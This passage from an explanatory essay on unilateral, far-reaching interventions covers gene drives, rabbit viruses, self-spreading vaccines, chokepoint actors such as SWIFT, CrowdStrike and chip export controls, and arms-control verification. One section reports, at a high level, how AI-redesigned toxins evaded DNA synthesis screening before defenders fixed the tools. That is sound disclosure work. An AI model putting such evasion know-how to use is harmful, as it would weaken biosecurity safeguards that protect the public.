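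How well institutions work is harder to settle, because people can read the same record differently. The recombinant DNA pause supports Critch's view, but the failure to ban gain-of-function research counts against it. Neither case involved a technology that governments saw as a threat to their own survival, so neither is a very good guide to how they would respond to AGI.

**Whether anyone can undo the act** matters for both errors. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is milder for reversible acts, which may only waste some effort or lead people who disagree to keep undoing each other's work. Seizing power could be permanent. Waiting doesn't guarantee safety either, because it could end in human extinction, which is also permanent. A developer could reduce the danger by having its shutdown expire unless several governments voted to renew it. Rival states would then have less reason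 to attack, but only if they believed that the developer would let it expire.

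## What happens when a biological fix spreads by itself?

Nobody has carried out a pivotal act, so the dispute about one rests largely on guesses. Biology offers real cases to learn from, since people have released viruses that then spread across whole countries without further help. Gene drives could spread a chosen gene in much the same way. One team might reduce a disease across a region with a single release, which would also affect people who never agreed to it.

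### How a gene drive copies itself

An animal normally passes each of its two copies of a gene to about half of its offspring, but a gene drive is passed to more than half. *Harnessing Wolbachia cytoplasmic incompatibility alleles for confined gene drive* divides engineered drives into suppression drives, which shrink or eliminate a population, and modification drives, which spread a trait, such as resistance to the malaria parasite, through a population.

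The homing drive is the type of gene drive that researchers have tested most in malaria mosquitoes. If a mosquito inherits the drive from only one parent, the drive cuts the matching chromosome from the other parent in the cells that make the mosquito's eggs or sperm. The cell repairs the cut by copying from the chromosome that carries the drive, so both chromosomes then have it. The mosquito passes the drive to nearly all its offspring, and the process repeats in them.

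Let q be the share of gene copies in the population that carry the drive, and c the share of attempts in which the copying works. If animals mate at random and the drive does them no harm, the share in the next generation is:

q' = q + c·q(1 − q)

With c = 0 this is ordinary inheritance, and q stays the same. With c = 0.95, a drive that starts at 1 percent passes 99 percent in ten generations. The last column shows the same drive if carriers have 30 percent fewer offspring than other animals:

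| Generation | No cost to carriers | 30 percent fewer offspring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 4% | 2% |
| 4 | 14% | 3% |
| 6 | 42% | 7% |
| 8 | 87% | 12% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 24% |
| 15 | over 99.9% | 92% |

While the drive is rare, its share grows by a factor of (1 + c)(1 − s) per generation, where s is the fraction of offspring that carriers lose. It spreads as long as this factor is above 1, so with c = 0.95 it could take over a population even if carriers lost almost half their offspring. An ordinary gene that caused any such loss would disappear.

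A suppression drive typically disables a gene that females need to reproduce, but a female with one working copy can still lay eggs. Early on, few females inherit the drive from both parents, so it spreads easily. Once it is common, most females are sterile and the population collapses.

The main obstacle to the drive is resistance. Sometimes the cell repairs the cut by joining the broken ends, which can change the sequence so that the drive no longer recognises it. If the changed gene still works, its carriers have more offspring than mosquitoes with the drive, so resistance can spread.

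The speed also depends on the species. Ten generations take about a year in malaria mosquitoes but more than two centuries in elephants. Bacteria and viruses don't reproduce sexually, so this method wouldn't work on them.

### Mosquitoes in cages

Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues (2018), in *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression*, tested a suppression drive in *Anopheles gambiae*, the main carrier of malaria in Africa. The drive targets a gene that controls sexual development. The team put 600 mosquitoes in each of two cages, a quarter of them males with one copy of the drive. According to the report of the *Second WIN International Conference*, the drive reached every mosquito within 7 to 11 generations, and egg production fell until both populations died out. By the formula above, a drive starting from the same share would pass 99 percent in only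 six generations. The real drive was probably slower because carriers had fewer offspring.

An earlier drive, which targeted a different female fertility gene, spread as predicted for four generations but began to disappear from the eighth. *Modelling the suppression of a malaria vector using a CRISPR-Cas9 gene drive* explains that resistant versions of the gene had emerged that worked as well as the original. The newer target is less prone to resistance because its sequence barely varies between related mosquito species, which suggests that most changes to it would stop the gene working.

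*Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages* (Hammond et al., 2021) reports a repeat of the test in large indoor cages, where mosquitoes of mixed ages could feed and mate more naturally than in small cages. The drive eliminated the populations within a year, and no resistance took hold. News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* reports another success from December 2025, with a drive that also makes most offspring male.

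Even a large cage holds far fewer insects than a region does. If a harmless resistant mutation arises once in a million births, it would have a 0.6 percent chance of appearing over ten generations of 600 caged mosquitoes. In a wild population with 100 million births per generation, about 100 mosquitoes would be born with it each generation.

A drive can spread very widely and still fail to eliminate mosquitoes across a large area. In a cage, every mosquito can reach every other, but outdoors a drive can empty one area and die out there before mosquitoes without it move back in. *Anopheles homing suppression drive candidates exhibit unexpected performance differences in simulations* found that one drive that had eliminated a caged population often failed to eliminate a simulated population in open country, where the drive and the normal gene both persisted.

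### How few animals would be enough

In *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive* (2018), Noble, Adlam and colleagues used mathematical models based on existing experiments to test whether resistance would at least make an accidental escape harmless, as some researchers had hoped. Kevin Esvelt, one of the scientists who first proposed this type of drive, was a co-author. The team found that resistance would keep a modification drive from reaching every animal in a large population, but that even the least effective drives then reported would probably invade. In the models, a small number of animals was often enough to start an invasion, and the drive then spread to other populations connected by very little migration.

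A rough calculation shows why. In a stable population, an animal leaves an average of two surviving offspring and passes a given gene copy to one of them. It passes a drive with c = 0.95 to an average of 1.95. If the number varies randomly around that average, the drive from a single escaped animal has about a 78 percent chance of spreading rather than dying out. If the drive reduces fitness by 30 percent, as in the table, the chance is 48 percent for one escaped animal and 96 percent for five.

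Family size varies more in real populations than simple models assume, which makes a gene drive more likely to die out by chance. Noble and colleagues examined family size, inbreeding and existing resistance, and found that none would prevent invasion in realistic conditions. They concluded that nobody should develop or field-test standard drives in regions where the target species lives.

Gene drives against malaria are meant to spread widely, but in conservation that could be a disaster. Esvelt and Gemmell (2017), in *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, discuss New Zealand's plan to get rid of all its rats, possums and stoats by 2050. The possums came from Australia, where they are native and protected by law. If a few possums carrying a gene drive reached Australia as stowaways, the drive could spread through the native population.

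### Drives that are meant to stop

Esvelt and others have therefore proposed gene drives that eventually stop spreading. A daisy-chain drive has separate elements. The first causes the second to copy itself, and the second does the same for the third, which carries the desired trait. Nothing copies the first element, so it slowly disappears if its carriers have fewer offspring than non-carriers. If they have 10 percent fewer, its share falls to about 12 percent of the original level after 20 generations. The second element then loses its advantage, and later the third does too.

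*Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines* (2020), from the European Food Safety Authority, described daisy chains as theoretical and expected them to limit geographic spread only to some degree. Modelling supports that caution. *Invasion and migration of spatially self‐limiting gene drives* (2018) compared three local designs and found that the daisy chain needed the smallest release but was the worst at staying local. When the trait reduced carriers' fitness by up to 30 percent, the drive was practically unable to stay local, even if only 0.5 percent of animals moved between populations in each generation. Verkuijl, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Daisy-chain gene drives*, found that the chain could also break up and hardly spread when copying was less efficient or resistance appeared.

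With most gene drive designs, a drive that can start from a few animals can also start from a few strays in other populations, while one that spreads only above a certain share of the population stays local but needs a large release. In *Modelling daisy quorum drive*, de Haas, Kläy and colleagues (2024) explored a design that begins as the first kind and turns into the second.

Another approach is to make the drive depend on repeated releases. *A male-drive female-sterile system for the self-limited control of the malaria mosquito* (Strampelli, Willis and colleagues, 2025) describes a drive that sterilises every female that inherits it, so only males can pass it on. It eliminated caged populations when the team kept adding males. A government could change its mind about using such a drive, since the effect should fade once the releases stop. But it would have to run a long programme that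 needs factories, staff and permission every year, much like spraying insecticide.

### Who gives permission?

A gene drive that spreads across borders affects countries that never authorised it. The main international forum for this problem is the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty that nearly every state has joined, though the United States hasn't. In 2016 its members noted that their earlier call for precaution could also apply to some organisms with gene drives.

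In 2018, some campaigners and governments wanted a moratorium. The members instead adopted a decision, *Synthetic biology*, that asks governments to consider releases, including experimental ones, only when:

- scientists have assessed the risks of that particular case
- measures are in place to avoid or minimise harm
- the government has, where appropriate, sought or obtained the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected

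Both sides claimed success. Legal Planet's *No Restrictive Language on Gene Drives* (2018) reported that the members had rejected a decision resembling a moratorium. Saez (2018), in *UN Biodiversity Convention Agrees On Precautionary Approach To Synthetic Biology*, reported that groups that had called for a moratorium welcomed the result. The wording allows both readings. A government could argue that it had "sought" a community's consent even if the community refused, and the conditions don't give neighbouring states a veto.

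The Convention's biosafety agreement, the Cartagena Protocol, also requires countries to notify others if a modified organism may cross the border by accident and do significant harm. This helps those countries prepare but doesn't let them refuse. A state that wanted to eliminate malaria could therefore decide the outcome for neighbours that had doubts, as the most eager state does in Weitzman's free-driver problem.

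Later rules have mostly been voluntary. In 2024 the members welcomed new guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives, which the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, a group that supports the work, called a positive outcome. The broader conservation movement is split. In October 2025, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which brings together governments and campaign groups, narrowly rejected a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered organisms into the wild in favour of judging each case separately, according to Down To Earth's *Amid concurrence and disagreement over various issues, SBSTTA28 ends in Nairobi* (2026).

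In August 2026, negotiators preparing for the Convention's next conference couldn't agree whether its members should adopt a plan on synthetic biology or only take note of it, or whether to call the plan voluntary, so they left both questions in square brackets in their draft decision. The conference closed in Yerevan on 31 October. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of modified organisms, but doesn't mention a moratorium. The members will next meet in 2028, in Ecuador.

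### What happened in Burkina Faso

National permission can be just as uncertain. Target Malaria, a research consortium with money from the Gates Foundation, began working in Burkina Faso in 2012. It planned to start with modified mosquitoes that had no gene drive, to build experience and trust. In July 2019 the local team released sterile males, the first genetically modified mosquitoes released in Africa.

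The next step was a strain that produces mostly male offspring, which don't bite. Target Malaria (2025) says that the national biosafety and environmental agencies approved a release in July 2025, and that an ethics committee and the villages involved also agreed. On 11 August the team released about 16,000 males in the village of Souroukoudingan. A week later, judicial police raided the institute. Kupferschmidt (2025), in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*, reports that they sealed its laboratories and searched staff's pockets for mosquitoes. On 22 August the government ended the project.

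According to Pulselive Kenya's *Why Burkina Faso has shut down Bill Gates-backed anti-malaria project*, a coalition of local groups called the technology unpredictable, and other critics objected that foreign scientists were using Africans as test subjects. The military government, which took power in 2022, had also closed down other foreign-funded organisations. It is hard to know how much concerns about the technology contributed to the shutdown, since the released insects had no gene drive.

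The government was still able to reverse the release, more or less. The scientists killed the mosquitoes left in their laboratory, and officials had Souroukoudingan sprayed with insecticide. If the males had carried a self-sustaining drive and a few had survived, spraying one village wouldn't have been enough to stop it. If the drive had crossed into a neighbouring country such as Mali or Ghana, Burkina Faso's government couldn't have controlled it.

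By late 2026, nobody had released a gene-drive mosquito. UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves* (2026) reports that Target Malaria hopes to begin field trials in an African country by 2030, and that a Ugandan institute is studying the male-biased strain in containment. Delay also does harm, since malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024. Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's disease control agency, wants African countries to assess the evidence themselves, own the data and make the final decision. He has also asked who would pay for any harm and whether anyone could stop a release once it had begun.

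### The rabbit viruses

People have released self-spreading agents against rabbits, with and without permission. The myxoma virus causes only mild disease in its natural hosts, rabbits of the Americas, but it kills European rabbits. Australia released it in 1950 to control the descendants of animals like Thomas Austin's. Mosquitoes carried it along the river valleys, and at first it killed more than 99 percent of the rabbits it infected. When some people feared that it was causing an outbreak of brain disease in humans, three leading scientists injected themselves with it to show it was harmless to people.

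In June 1952, Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, a retired French doctor, infected two rabbits with myxomatosis on his walled estate west of Paris because rabbits were damaging it. He expected the walls to contain the disease. Within months it had spread far beyond the estate, perhaps because a poacher carried off an infected animal. By the end of 1954 it had killed about 90 percent of the wild rabbits in France and reached Britain, Spain and much of the rest of western Europe.

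Farmers and foresters benefited, while hunters and rabbit breeders were harmed. Predators that depend on rabbits, such as the Iberian lynx, lost much of their food. In Britain, the large blue butterfly lost its habitat because rabbits no longer kept the grass short, and it died out in 1979.

The law had little effect on any of this. A French court convicted Armand-Delille in 1955 and fined him 5,000 francs, a small sum. In 1956 a former head of the French forestry service presented him with a gold medal. Some British farmers helped spread the disease by moving sick rabbits, until Parliament made that an offence in 1954.

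Evolution then weakened the fix. Rabbits infected with slightly milder strains lived longer, which gave mosquitoes and fleas more time to spread the virus, so those strains took over within a few years. The rabbits also became more resistant. The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues caught young wild rabbits at one Australian lake and infected them with the same laboratory strain each time. The strain killed 90 percent at first, and about 26 percent after the population had been through seven outbreaks.

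Rabbit numbers recovered, and Australia looked for a second virus. It chose a calicivirus that causes fatal internal bleeding and tested it in quarantine on Wardang Island, off South Australia. In October 1995 the virus reached the mainland, probably on flies, before the government had decided whether to release it. It killed millions of rabbits within weeks, and the government approved a national release in 1996. Rabbit numbers fell by up to 95 percent in some dry areas and much less in wetter ones.

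New Zealand's government refused permission to use the same virus in July 1997. Within weeks, farmers had smuggled it in and spread it themselves. The government couldn't get rid of it and soon made it legal to use. This is a clear case of the unilateralist's curse, since a few people who disagreed with the official decision were able to override it. The virus also didn't work very well, because very young rabbits survive the infection and become immune, and badly timed releases left many immune adults.

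Unlike myxoma, the calicivirus did not become milder. Australian rabbits developed some genetic resistance, and researchers later found that newer strains killed resistant rabbits more effectively than the original did. Flies pick up the virus from carcasses, so a strain can spread well by killing its host quickly. The two viruses evolved in different directions in the same animal on the same continent, which is a reason to distrust confident forecasts of how another virus would evolve.

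Brian Cooke and colleagues estimated that releasing rabbit viruses was worth about A$70 billion to Australian farming over sixty years. But a farmer in Australia and a lynx conservationist in Spain would disagree about whether the viruses were a success.

### Vaccines that pass from animal to animal

Some researchers want to use spreading viruses to protect animals instead of killing them. Many human diseases come from wild animals, and nobody can catch and inject millions of rats or bats. A weakened virus carrying a harmless piece of a dangerous one could vaccinate them as it spread from animal to animal.

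Spanish scientists tested a self-spreading rabbit vaccine in 1999 on Isla del Aire, a small island off Menorca. They made it from a weakened myxoma virus with an added piece of a rabbit calicivirus, so that it would protect rabbits from both viruses. They caught 147 rabbits, vaccinated about half and released them all. When they caught rabbits again a month later, more than half of the unvaccinated ones had antibodies too. The vaccine never came into general use.

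Around the same time, Australian researchers were trying to engineer a myxoma virus that would make rabbits sterile. Spain wanted more rabbits for its hunters and predators, while Australia wanted as few as possible, so either virus could have ruined the other country's project if it had reached the other continent.

More recent proposals aim at diseases that people catch from animals, such as Lassa fever, which spreads from African rats. Supporters, including the biologists Scott Nuismer and James Bull, point out that a vaccine doesn't need to spread forever. If each vaccinated animal passes the vaccine to an average of r others, and r is below 1, each injection protects an average of 1/(1 − r) animals before the vaccine dies out. With r = 0.8, that is five animals.

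This safeguard works only while r stays below 1. Natural selection favours mutations that help a virus spread, and one that raised r from 0.8 to 1.2 could let the vaccine keep spreading indefinitely. The virus could also lose the added piece and stop protecting anyone. In 2022 the biosecurity researcher Filippa Lentzos and colleagues wrote that scientists had long considered laboratory-modified viruses too unstable to release safely, and warned that work on self-spreading vaccines was eroding this norm without much public discussion. They also worried that the same methods could help someone make a weapon.

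From the late 1970s, European governments dropped baits containing rabies vaccine for foxes to eat, and over several decades this slower method eliminated the disease in foxes across most of western Europe. The method doesn't depend on the vaccine spreading from fox to fox, but each country had to keep distributing baits, and a neighbour that stopped could let rabies back in.

### Who has to deal with it afterwards?

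A self-spreading agent easily passes the first of the three tests, because the outcome changes even if everyone else carries on as before. The other two tests depend on other people's cooperation. Someone has to trap mosquitoes in each affected country to see whether the gene drive has arrived, whether resistance is growing and whether another species has become the carrier. A laboratory in London can't do this across Africa without local staff, access to land and permission to take samples.

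Some people will also have to protect themselves from the fix. Armand-Delille infected two rabbits with myxomatosis in 1952, and European breeders and pet owners still pay to vaccinate their rabbits against it. A country that didn't want a gene drive would face similar costs, no matter who had released it.

Scientists have suggested repairing a bad gene drive with a second one. *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases* describes a reversal drive that would overwrite the first, and an immunising drive that would spread in advance to protect a population. But the repair would leave its own synthetic genes in the wild, and it would need release permits in countries that had just had a bad experience with a gene drive. It also wouldn't bring back a population that the first drive had eliminated.

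One country can release a gene drive on its own, but removing it depends on every country it has reached, which makes removal a weakest-link problem. If six countries used a reversal drive to clear the original and a seventh refused, mosquitoes from the seventh could keep carrying the original back across the border.

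## Which actors can make a decision that reaches everyone else?

A gene drive reaches everyone because it copies itself. A chokepoint actor, such as a large company or a government, can reach almost as many people because millions already depend on something it controls.

### What makes a chokepoint

A chokepoint exists only where there are few suppliers and customers can't quickly switch between them. It is strongest when changes take effect by default.

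Suppose a company supplies 60 percent of the users of some kind of software and adds a safety feature. If the feature is off by default and 5 percent of the company's users turn it on, it protects 3 percent of all users. If it is on by default and 5 percent turn it off, it protects 57 percent. But users will leave if the feature annoys them more than switching to a competitor would, so this kind of control works best for changes that users don't mind.

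States can use chokepoints too. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that global networks concentrate power in a few hubs, which some states can use to gather information or shut out opponents. They say this requires legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that allow the government to use it. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage it brings, so a state may only need to threaten to use a hub.

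One of Farrell and Newman's case studies is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between more than 11,000 financial institutions. In March 2012, after pressure from the United States, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European Union sanctions. Banks elsewhere could no longer exchange SWIFT messages with the disconnected banks, whether or not they agreed with the decision. Iran's oil exports fell sharply, but Europe also stopped buying its oil that year, so the two effects are hard to separate.

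### Encryption by default

Cloudflare relays traffic between websites and their visitors to speed it up and protect it. On 29 September 2014, it began turning on encryption for customers who used its free service, so that eavesdroppers couldn't read or alter the traffic. Cloudflare (2014) said that about 2 million websites had encryption the day before, and that it would double that number by the end of the day.

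Cloudflare encrypted its customers' websites without the owners doing anything. According to Help Net Security's *CloudFlare offers free SSL encryption*, cost and complexity had kept the share of encrypted sites below 0.4 percent. This doubled that share, but more than 99 percent of sites still had no encryption, because Cloudflare could change only its own customers' sites.

The change was also limited in ways that weakened the protection but gave customers little reason to object. Cloudflare's *Introducing Universal SSL* explains that unencrypted visits would still work unless the site owner blocked them. For many sites, the encryption covered only the link between the visitor and Cloudflare, and the owner had to secure the rest of the route.

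Browser makers can impose changes that cost other people money. A website proves its identity with a certificate from a certificate company, and each browser decides which certificates to accept. In 2019 a certificate could last 825 days, which gave anyone who stole its key a long time to impersonate the site. The browser makers wanted a shorter limit, but the proposal failed that September when about two-thirds of the certificate companies voted against it in the industry's standards forum.

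In February 2020 Apple announced that from that September, Safari would reject new certificates valid for more than 398 days. Certificate companies could still sell longer ones, but no one wanted a certificate that would fail on every iPhone. Google and Mozilla adopted the same limit. In 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to cut the limit to 47 days by 2029, and this time no one voted against it.

### Cleaning other people's servers

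In early 2021, hackers broke into computers running Microsoft Exchange, an email program for organisations, and installed web shells, small programs that let them back in later. The US government published a warning on 10 March. Hunton's *Court Authorizes FBI to Remove Web Shells from Compromised Microsoft Exchange Servers* says that owners removed web shells from thousands of machines but hundreds remained.

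On 13 April, with a court's permission, the FBI removed web shells from as many of the remaining US machines as it could. It sent a command through each web shell telling the server to delete the shell. It could do this because the hackers had left a way in and because American courts had authority over computers in the United States. It couldn't have done the same for a server in Brazil without Brazil's help.

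The Justice Department warned that owners might still have to patch the Exchange software and remove the hackers from their networks. A server that the FBI had cleaned could therefore be just as easy to break into the next day. The FBI could have installed the patch itself, but a bad installation could have cut off an organisation's email.

TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers* reports that the FBI removed the shells without telling the servers' owners or getting their consent. A judge approved the command, which did only one thing. But if courts routinely allowed such operations, the police would have a standing power to enter computers whose owners were victims, not suspects.

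### When the default is wrong

CrowdStrike, a security company, sends frequent updates to its customers' computers so that its software can recognise new attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent a faulty file that made Windows computers crash, and many couldn't restart. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then the file had crashed about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft.

That was less than 1 percent of Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

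It took CrowdStrike little effort to send the file, but someone had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. If the company had first sent the file to a random 1 percent of those machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 of them would have crashed. It has since started releasing such updates in stages, which delays protection for the last group when an update blocks an attack that is already under way.

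### DNA orders

Scientists who design a protein on a computer usually order the DNA that encodes it from a synthesis company. Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science said on a Microsoft Research podcast that this is a good place for a safeguard, because a biological threat can't hurt anyone until someone physically makes it. Many companies check who their customers are and use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences.

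In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft found that freely available AI tools could redesign a toxin so that biosecurity screening software no longer recognised it. They kept the finding quiet while they worked on a fix with software makers and synthesis companies, then published the work in *Science* in October 2025. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the team generated about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins. The software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the altered ones.

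Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, reports that one tool flagged only about 23 percent of the altered versions. After the upgrades, the tools caught 72 percent on average and nearly all of the most hazardous designs. The remaining 28 percent is less worrying than it sounds, because the team mainly aimed to catch designs likely to keep the original protein's shape, and many of the others probably wouldn't work.

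The team did not make any of the proteins. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) cites a later laboratory study that used harmless proteins. That study suggested that the design tools tested may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and get past the upgraded software.

The repair spread quickly because only a few companies make screening software. Wittmann said on the podcast that all the major platforms had repaired the original flaw within a week or two, while Ticong reports that most vendors issued upgrades. In about July 2024 the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with more than 40 members in 10 countries. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz imagined such repairs arriving in the background, like a Windows update. But the consortium's members still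 had to install the new software, and companies outside it might not have screened orders at all.

In the United States, screening was still voluntary when the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) described the system. Some companies skip it to save money, which gives them an advantage over those that pay for it. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, found that uptake is uneven worldwide and that many providers, particularly in poorer countries, have no legal duty to screen. As in Bostrom's example of lax laboratory rules, an attacker can look for a provider that doesn't screen.

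Governments can narrow this gap by using their power as customers. In 2024 the US government set rules that would limit federal research money to synthesis companies that screen, but by October 2025 it was rewriting them. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill from Senators Cotton and Klobuchar that would require every company selling to American customers to screen, with audits and tests in which people try to get past the software. Foreign companies would have to comply or lose the American market, much as certificate companies had to accept Apple's limit. A California bill would set similar requirements in the state, according to The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

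Any repair will also become outdated. Wittmann and colleagues conclude that the upgraded screening tools still work against widely used design software, but would fail if AI could design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. James Diggans, head of biosecurity policy at the synthesis company Twist Bioscience, wants the test repeated every six months. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* argues that better screening will probably need AI as well.

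Some attackers don't need a DNA supplier, because a state can make its own DNA and laboratories can now buy benchtop machines that make it. Ticong quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who worries that attention to software flaws distracts from states' secret weapons programmes.

### The machines behind AI chips

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of advanced chips, and a few companies dominate their supply. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them, along with roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips of all kinds. TSMC prints the chips' tiny circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, a Dutch company, makes.

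A competitor would also have to replace ASML's suppliers, such as the German company Zeiss, which makes the mirrors. The United States has legal influence over the whole chain because it claims authority over foreign products made with American designs, software and parts, which go into nearly every step.

The Dutch government has kept ASML from sending any of these machines to China since 2019. In October 2022 the United States also restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and many of the tools for making them. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had to use older machines and print the finest layers in several passes, which costs more and ruins more chips. In June 2025 a US official told Congress that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, while Nvidia sells millions. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company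 DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on chips, not money.

The controls have also had gaps. Nvidia designed chips for China that fell just below the 2022 limits, and DeepSeek said it used 2,048 of them to train its V3 model. The United States tightened the limits in 2023. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers hide their sales. Chips that could report their location or use would make smuggling harder. Chinese companies can also legally rent chips in other countries' data centres.

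The US government has not applied the controls consistently either. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for China, and that summer it allowed them again. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. Supporters of such sales argue that a complete ban would drive Nvidia's Chinese customers to Huawei. Chinese officials have pressed companies to avoid Nvidia's chips.

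A chip shortage is more likely to delay a developer than to stop it. If algorithms kept improving at the rate in the OpenAI estimate that Ngo cited, a developer with a tenth of a rival's computing power would match the rival's result a little over four years later. Faster algorithmic progress or copying the rival's methods would shorten the delay. By late 2026, export controls had probably held back Chinese chipmaking, but Chinese companies were still releasing some of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

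China is also looking for a substitute for ASML's machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype, but it had not yet produced working chips. The government was aiming for 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

### Giving defenders a head start

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can decide who uses it and can withdraw access later. In April 2026 Anthropic chose not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It instead gave access to a group that included Microsoft, Google, Apple and the Linux Foundation, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool.

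Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that more than 99 percent of all the flaws it had found were not yet repaired. That was an early count from the company that built the model, but it shows that the delay comes after a flaw is found, when someone has to confirm it and the people who maintain the software have to write a repair that doesn't break anything else.

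Suppose a model finds 5,000 flaws and maintainers can repair 100 a week. In a six-month head start, they repair 2,600, or 52 percent. If 80 percent of users install each repair, this closes about 42 percent of the openings. Doubling the number of maintainers would close more openings, but doubling the number of flaws found would not.

The result also depends on which flaws the maintainers repair first. When Google repairs its Chrome browser, most copies update automatically, unlike copies of Log4j. A head start therefore helps defenders most when they are chokepoint actors. For other defenders, publishing a repair can increase the danger for a while, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

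This approach gives one company a lot of influence over who counts as a defender. A small hospital or a government outside the developer's alliances may need the tool as much as Microsoft does. An excluded competitor might suspect a commercial motive. The head start ends when someone else builds an equally capable model and releases it more widely.

### How chokepoints weaken

Using a chokepoint gives others a reason to find a way around it, and Farrell and Newman warn against overuse. Russia started building its own payment messaging system in 2014, after Western politicians talked about cutting it off from SWIFT. China launched a payment system for its own currency in 2015. Neither matched SWIFT's reach, but they gave banks an alternative when several Russian banks lost access to SWIFT in 2022.

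A rival may also have its own chokepoint. China processes most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for several of them, and some carmakers had to stop production lines. It announced much wider controls that October, then suspended them for a year after an agreement with the United States.

Software suppliers depend on trust in a similar way. Many people leave automatic updates on because they expect them to be harmless. If governments used these updates to search computers, or companies used them to push unwanted products, more people would turn updates off and miss the security fixes.

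Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't withdraw it, correct it or see what people do with it, and users can train away its safeguards. A government could still try to control the chips that run the model. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so smugglers would need to move only a small number.

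## Can engineering make cooperation cheaper?

Chokepoints let a few actors impose changes on people who never agreed to them. Where nobody controls a chokepoint, or rivals each control their own, states have to make a deal, and each will worry that the other is cheating. Verification technology can reduce that worry by letting each side check that the other is keeping the deal.

### How good does a check have to be?

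Suppose two states agree not to train AI models above a certain size. A state that cheats gains G if nobody notices, and loses L if the other state catches it and responds, for example with sanctions. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth on average:

(1 − p)G − pL

Suppose a state that cheats on a deal gains G if it goes undetected and loses L if it is caught, while keeping the deal is worth 0. If the chance of detection is p, a state does better by keeping the deal when p is greater than G/(G + L). With G = 10 and L = 40, the threshold is 20 percent. If the chance of detection is only 10 percent, cheating is worth 5 on average, and each state will expect the other to cheat. A better sensor that raises the chance to 30 percent makes cheating worth −5, so the deal becomes stable even though neither government has changed its values.

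False alarms raise the chance of detection needed to deter cheating, because an honest state may be penalized too. If an honest state has a 5 percent chance of being falsely accused, it loses 2 on average by keeping the deal, and the chance of catching a cheat must be above 24 percent.

Secret projects are also harder to catch when they finish sooner. If inspectors have a 5 percent chance each month of noticing a project, they will catch 46 percent of those that last a year but only 19 percent, just below the original threshold, of those that last four months.

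The threshold is much higher when cheating could win everything. If G is 360 and L is still 40, it rises to 90 percent. Some people expect the first state with superintelligent AI to dominate all the others, after which a penalty would be useless. A ban on such AI would therefore need a check that detects cheating early and very reliably.

### Test bans and earthquakes

Nuclear arms control has the longest record of engineers trying to make rivals' promises checkable. In 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. Explosions in the air scatter radioactive dust that aircraft can collect, but the main sign of an underground test is a tremor that can look like a small earthquake. Inspectors could have visited suspicious sites, but the United States wanted at least seven visits a year and the Soviet Union offered no more than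 three. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal.

The United States paid for a large research programme on detecting nuclear tests, Project Vela, which put standard seismographs in about 120 stations around the world. Seismologists learned to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while an earthquake slips along a fault and produces stronger waves along the surface. Many earthquakes also start deeper than anyone can drill, which rules out an explosion.

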